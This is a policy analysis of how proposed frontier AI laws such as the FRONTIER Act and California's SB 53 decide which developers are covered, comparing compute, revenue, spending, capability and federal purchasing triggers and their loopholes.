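The biggest advantage of a compute test over a purchasing test is that it can apply earlier. In the earlier example of a developer that starts training in January and makes its first sale to an agency in December, SB 53 could apply 11 months before a purchasing test would. The FRONTIER Act also covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. The framework the Act requires must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, so the duties extend to models that never go on sale. But a company that newly qualifies as a large developer has 90 days to publish its framework, and no company has to publish one until a year after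 enactment.

Revenue is a slower trigger. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose first product becomes a huge success in February isn't a large developer until the following January. The FRONTIER Act reduces this delay by recalculating its 36-month totals on the first day of each month.

A capability test is circular when the duty it triggers is to run safety tests. If a law requires testing only for models that can help with cyberattacks, a developer has to test its model to find out whether it must test it. The Latta amendment avoids this problem because nobody has to use it. A company that wants the antitrust protection has to prove in court that it acted in good faith to reduce a covered risk. A mandatory rule needs a threshold based on something developers know in advance, and they usually know roughly how much compute they are about to use.

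### Verifying and avoiding the tests

A contract is usually easier to verify than a training run. Anyone can look up an ordinary federal contract, but a developer may never publish its compute figures. Officials could check those figures against a cloud company's bills if the developer rents its computers, but they would need access to internal records if it owns them.

The bill counts fine-tuning and other later training toward the 10^26 line, so a developer can't stay below the line by splitting its own training of a model into stages. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, is harder to deal with. The smaller model might need only 2 × 10^25 operations and still learn much of what a 3 × 10^26 model can do. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention distillation or expressly add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. The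 original RAISE Act did cover distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million.

Research spending depends partly on accounting choices. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" training and other development, however the company records it in its books. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion over three years on a data center that both trains models and serves customers, and has no other development costs. If it attributes 70 percent to training, its total is $8.4 billion and it isn't a very large developer. If it attributes 85 percent, its total is $10.2 billion and it meets the spending test. The regulations would need a rule for dividing the cost of shared computers, or developers would choose the percentage that suited them.

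The bill's definition of an affiliate may also leave a gap. It covers companies that control each other, or are under common control, "through an intermediary", while most laws on this subject also mention direct control. Under a literal reading, an AI lab that a software company owns directly might not be its affiliate, so the parent's revenue wouldn't count. A court might well reject that reading, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

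Companies can also distort a capability test by doing too little to find out what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a network when given one attempt and none of the usual hacking tools may succeed when given 100 attempts and good tools. Independent testers help, but only if they have enough time and access.

### How thresholds age

Compute thresholds can go out of date because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

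As computing gets cheaper, more companies can reach a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with models that are no longer among the most capable. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold costs about $139 million. If the rental price halves, so does the cost.

The FRONTIER Act lets officials correct only the second problem. They may raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but they may not lower them. The bill directs them to set each threshold at the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take better algorithms into account. Following those instructions could require a lower threshold, which only Congress could adopt. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold in either direction.

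A purchasing test needs no such adjustment, because it would still cover a much more efficient model that an agency bought in 2028. But its coverage changes whenever agencies change suppliers, even if no model has become more or less dangerous.

### Regulating models or companies

Compute and capability tests start from a model, while revenue and spending tests start from a company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer operates, including how it secures its research and uses models internally, and that a rule tied to one model's properties handles this poorly. They favor starting with companies and suggest spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that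 a spending test limits the bill to a "handful of companies" and spares startups.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend compute as a first filter because it can be measured before a model is released and tends to rise with capability. They don't think it should decide by itself what precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that compute's relationship to risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Her criticism weakens the case for compute, the usual model-based trigger, but it doesn't show that a company's spending is a better guide to danger.

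Much of the dispute depends on whether a small company can build a dangerous model. A spending test will cover nearly every developer that matters if frontier work keeps costing billions of dollars. But if distillation and better methods let a company with $20 million build a comparable model, the spending test will miss it, and a compute test may too.

The best trigger also depends on the duty being imposed. A company-based rule suits a problem like the July attack on Hugging Face, because the failure was in how OpenAI ran its tests. Once a model's weights are published, however, the developer's internal practices matter much less than what the model can do on someone else's computer.

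A purchasing test doesn't settle whether a rule should attach duties to the product or the seller, because a sale identifies both. A sale is also poor evidence of how dangerous either one is, which is the reason for combining the purchasing test with another test.

### Two combined tests

A rule could combine the tests by using a frontier threshold to choose the companies and a contract to bind them. For example, it could impose company-wide duties on every company that has any federal contract and meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large frontier developer. S. 5601 is close to this design. It uses the same spending threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but it has no compute threshold and adds a contract minimum.

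In the other combination, any sale to an agency triggers a review of the model, and the model's capability determines which duties apply. A model that can only summarize documents might require just a short form, while one that can break into computer networks might require strict access controls and incident reports.

A hypothetical developer sells one agency a chatbot for $1 in January 2027. The chatbot's model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Over the previous 36 months, the company earned $300 million and spent $1.4 billion on AI development. In March it starts training a new model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations, and it offers that model to the agency in November.

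Under the threshold-first rule, the company has no duties in January because its model is below the 10^26 compute threshold. It becomes covered in March, when the new training starts, because it already has a federal contract and meets both money tests. If the unfinished model gets onto the internet during a test in June, the company must report it.

Under the purchase-first rule, officials review the chatbot in January. If they find that it can break into poorly secured networks, the company must meet the strictest requirements for it, even though it is below the compute line. But they don't review the new model until November, after the June incident.

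The threshold-first rule therefore covers the new model eight months earlier, but only the purchase-first rule covers a dangerous older model. Drafters could combine the two, so that any purchase triggers a review of the model sold, and starting a training run above 10^26 operations extends the duties to the rest of the company.

Many products run on the same few models, which could reduce the cost of reviewing every purchase. If agencies buy 400 products built on 12 models, officials could test the 12 models and reuse the results, with a shorter check of what each product adds. The Great American AI Act draft would have had a federal center evaluate AI systems and produce resources to help agencies do the same.

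### Purchasing rules under a general law

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would make its section on emergency orders the only way for federal officials to limit a developer's work with a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A purchasing contract term that let an agency suspend a developer's internal use of a dangerous model would therefore probably be unenforceable. Terms requiring reports or better security seem more likely to be enforceable, because they don't restrict the model itself.

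By contrast, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would not affect state rules on what their own governments buy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists state procurement among the subjects the bill protects. California might therefore lose parts of SB 53 and still require outside audits for the AI it buys.

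Trahan's rewrite would reduce the states' need for that workaround. Her outline lets stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Purchasing as an interim measure

The best argument for using purchasing in the meantime is that it could take effect sooner. Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package had cleared committee by mid-September, as Saxena reported, but none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Even if that bill became law on June 30, 2027, large developers wouldn't have to publish their first frameworks until June 30, 2028. The reporting clause in S. 4656 could start appearing in new contracts after 30 days.

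A temporary purchasing rule could also improve the later law, as GSA's car standards did in the 1960s. Officials would learn which incident reports are useful and which definitions cause arguments, and could correct mistakes before the duties applied to everyone.

The best argument against a purchasing test is that a partial rule can make a general law seem less urgent. Lawmakers could tell voters that they had dealt with dangerous AI after regulating only federal suppliers. Large developers that already complied might prefer the contract rule to a general law, because they could avoid the rule by giving up government sales. This is more of a concern now because Lau and colleagues think voters in the November elections gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, and a narrow clause in the defense act could reduce the pressure to do more.

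Past cases don't show that a purchasing rule is likely to delay a wider law. Congress passed a general car safety law two years after its purchasing law for government cars. The 2020 act on connected devices still covers only federal use, but a wider law might have failed even without it.

Drafters can reduce the risk by making the purchasing rule easy to replace. The rule could use the same definitions as the pending general bill, so that developers wouldn't have to calculate their spending in two ways. Its duties could end when equivalent general duties take effect, which would work better than a fixed end date because that date could arrive before Congress had passed anything.
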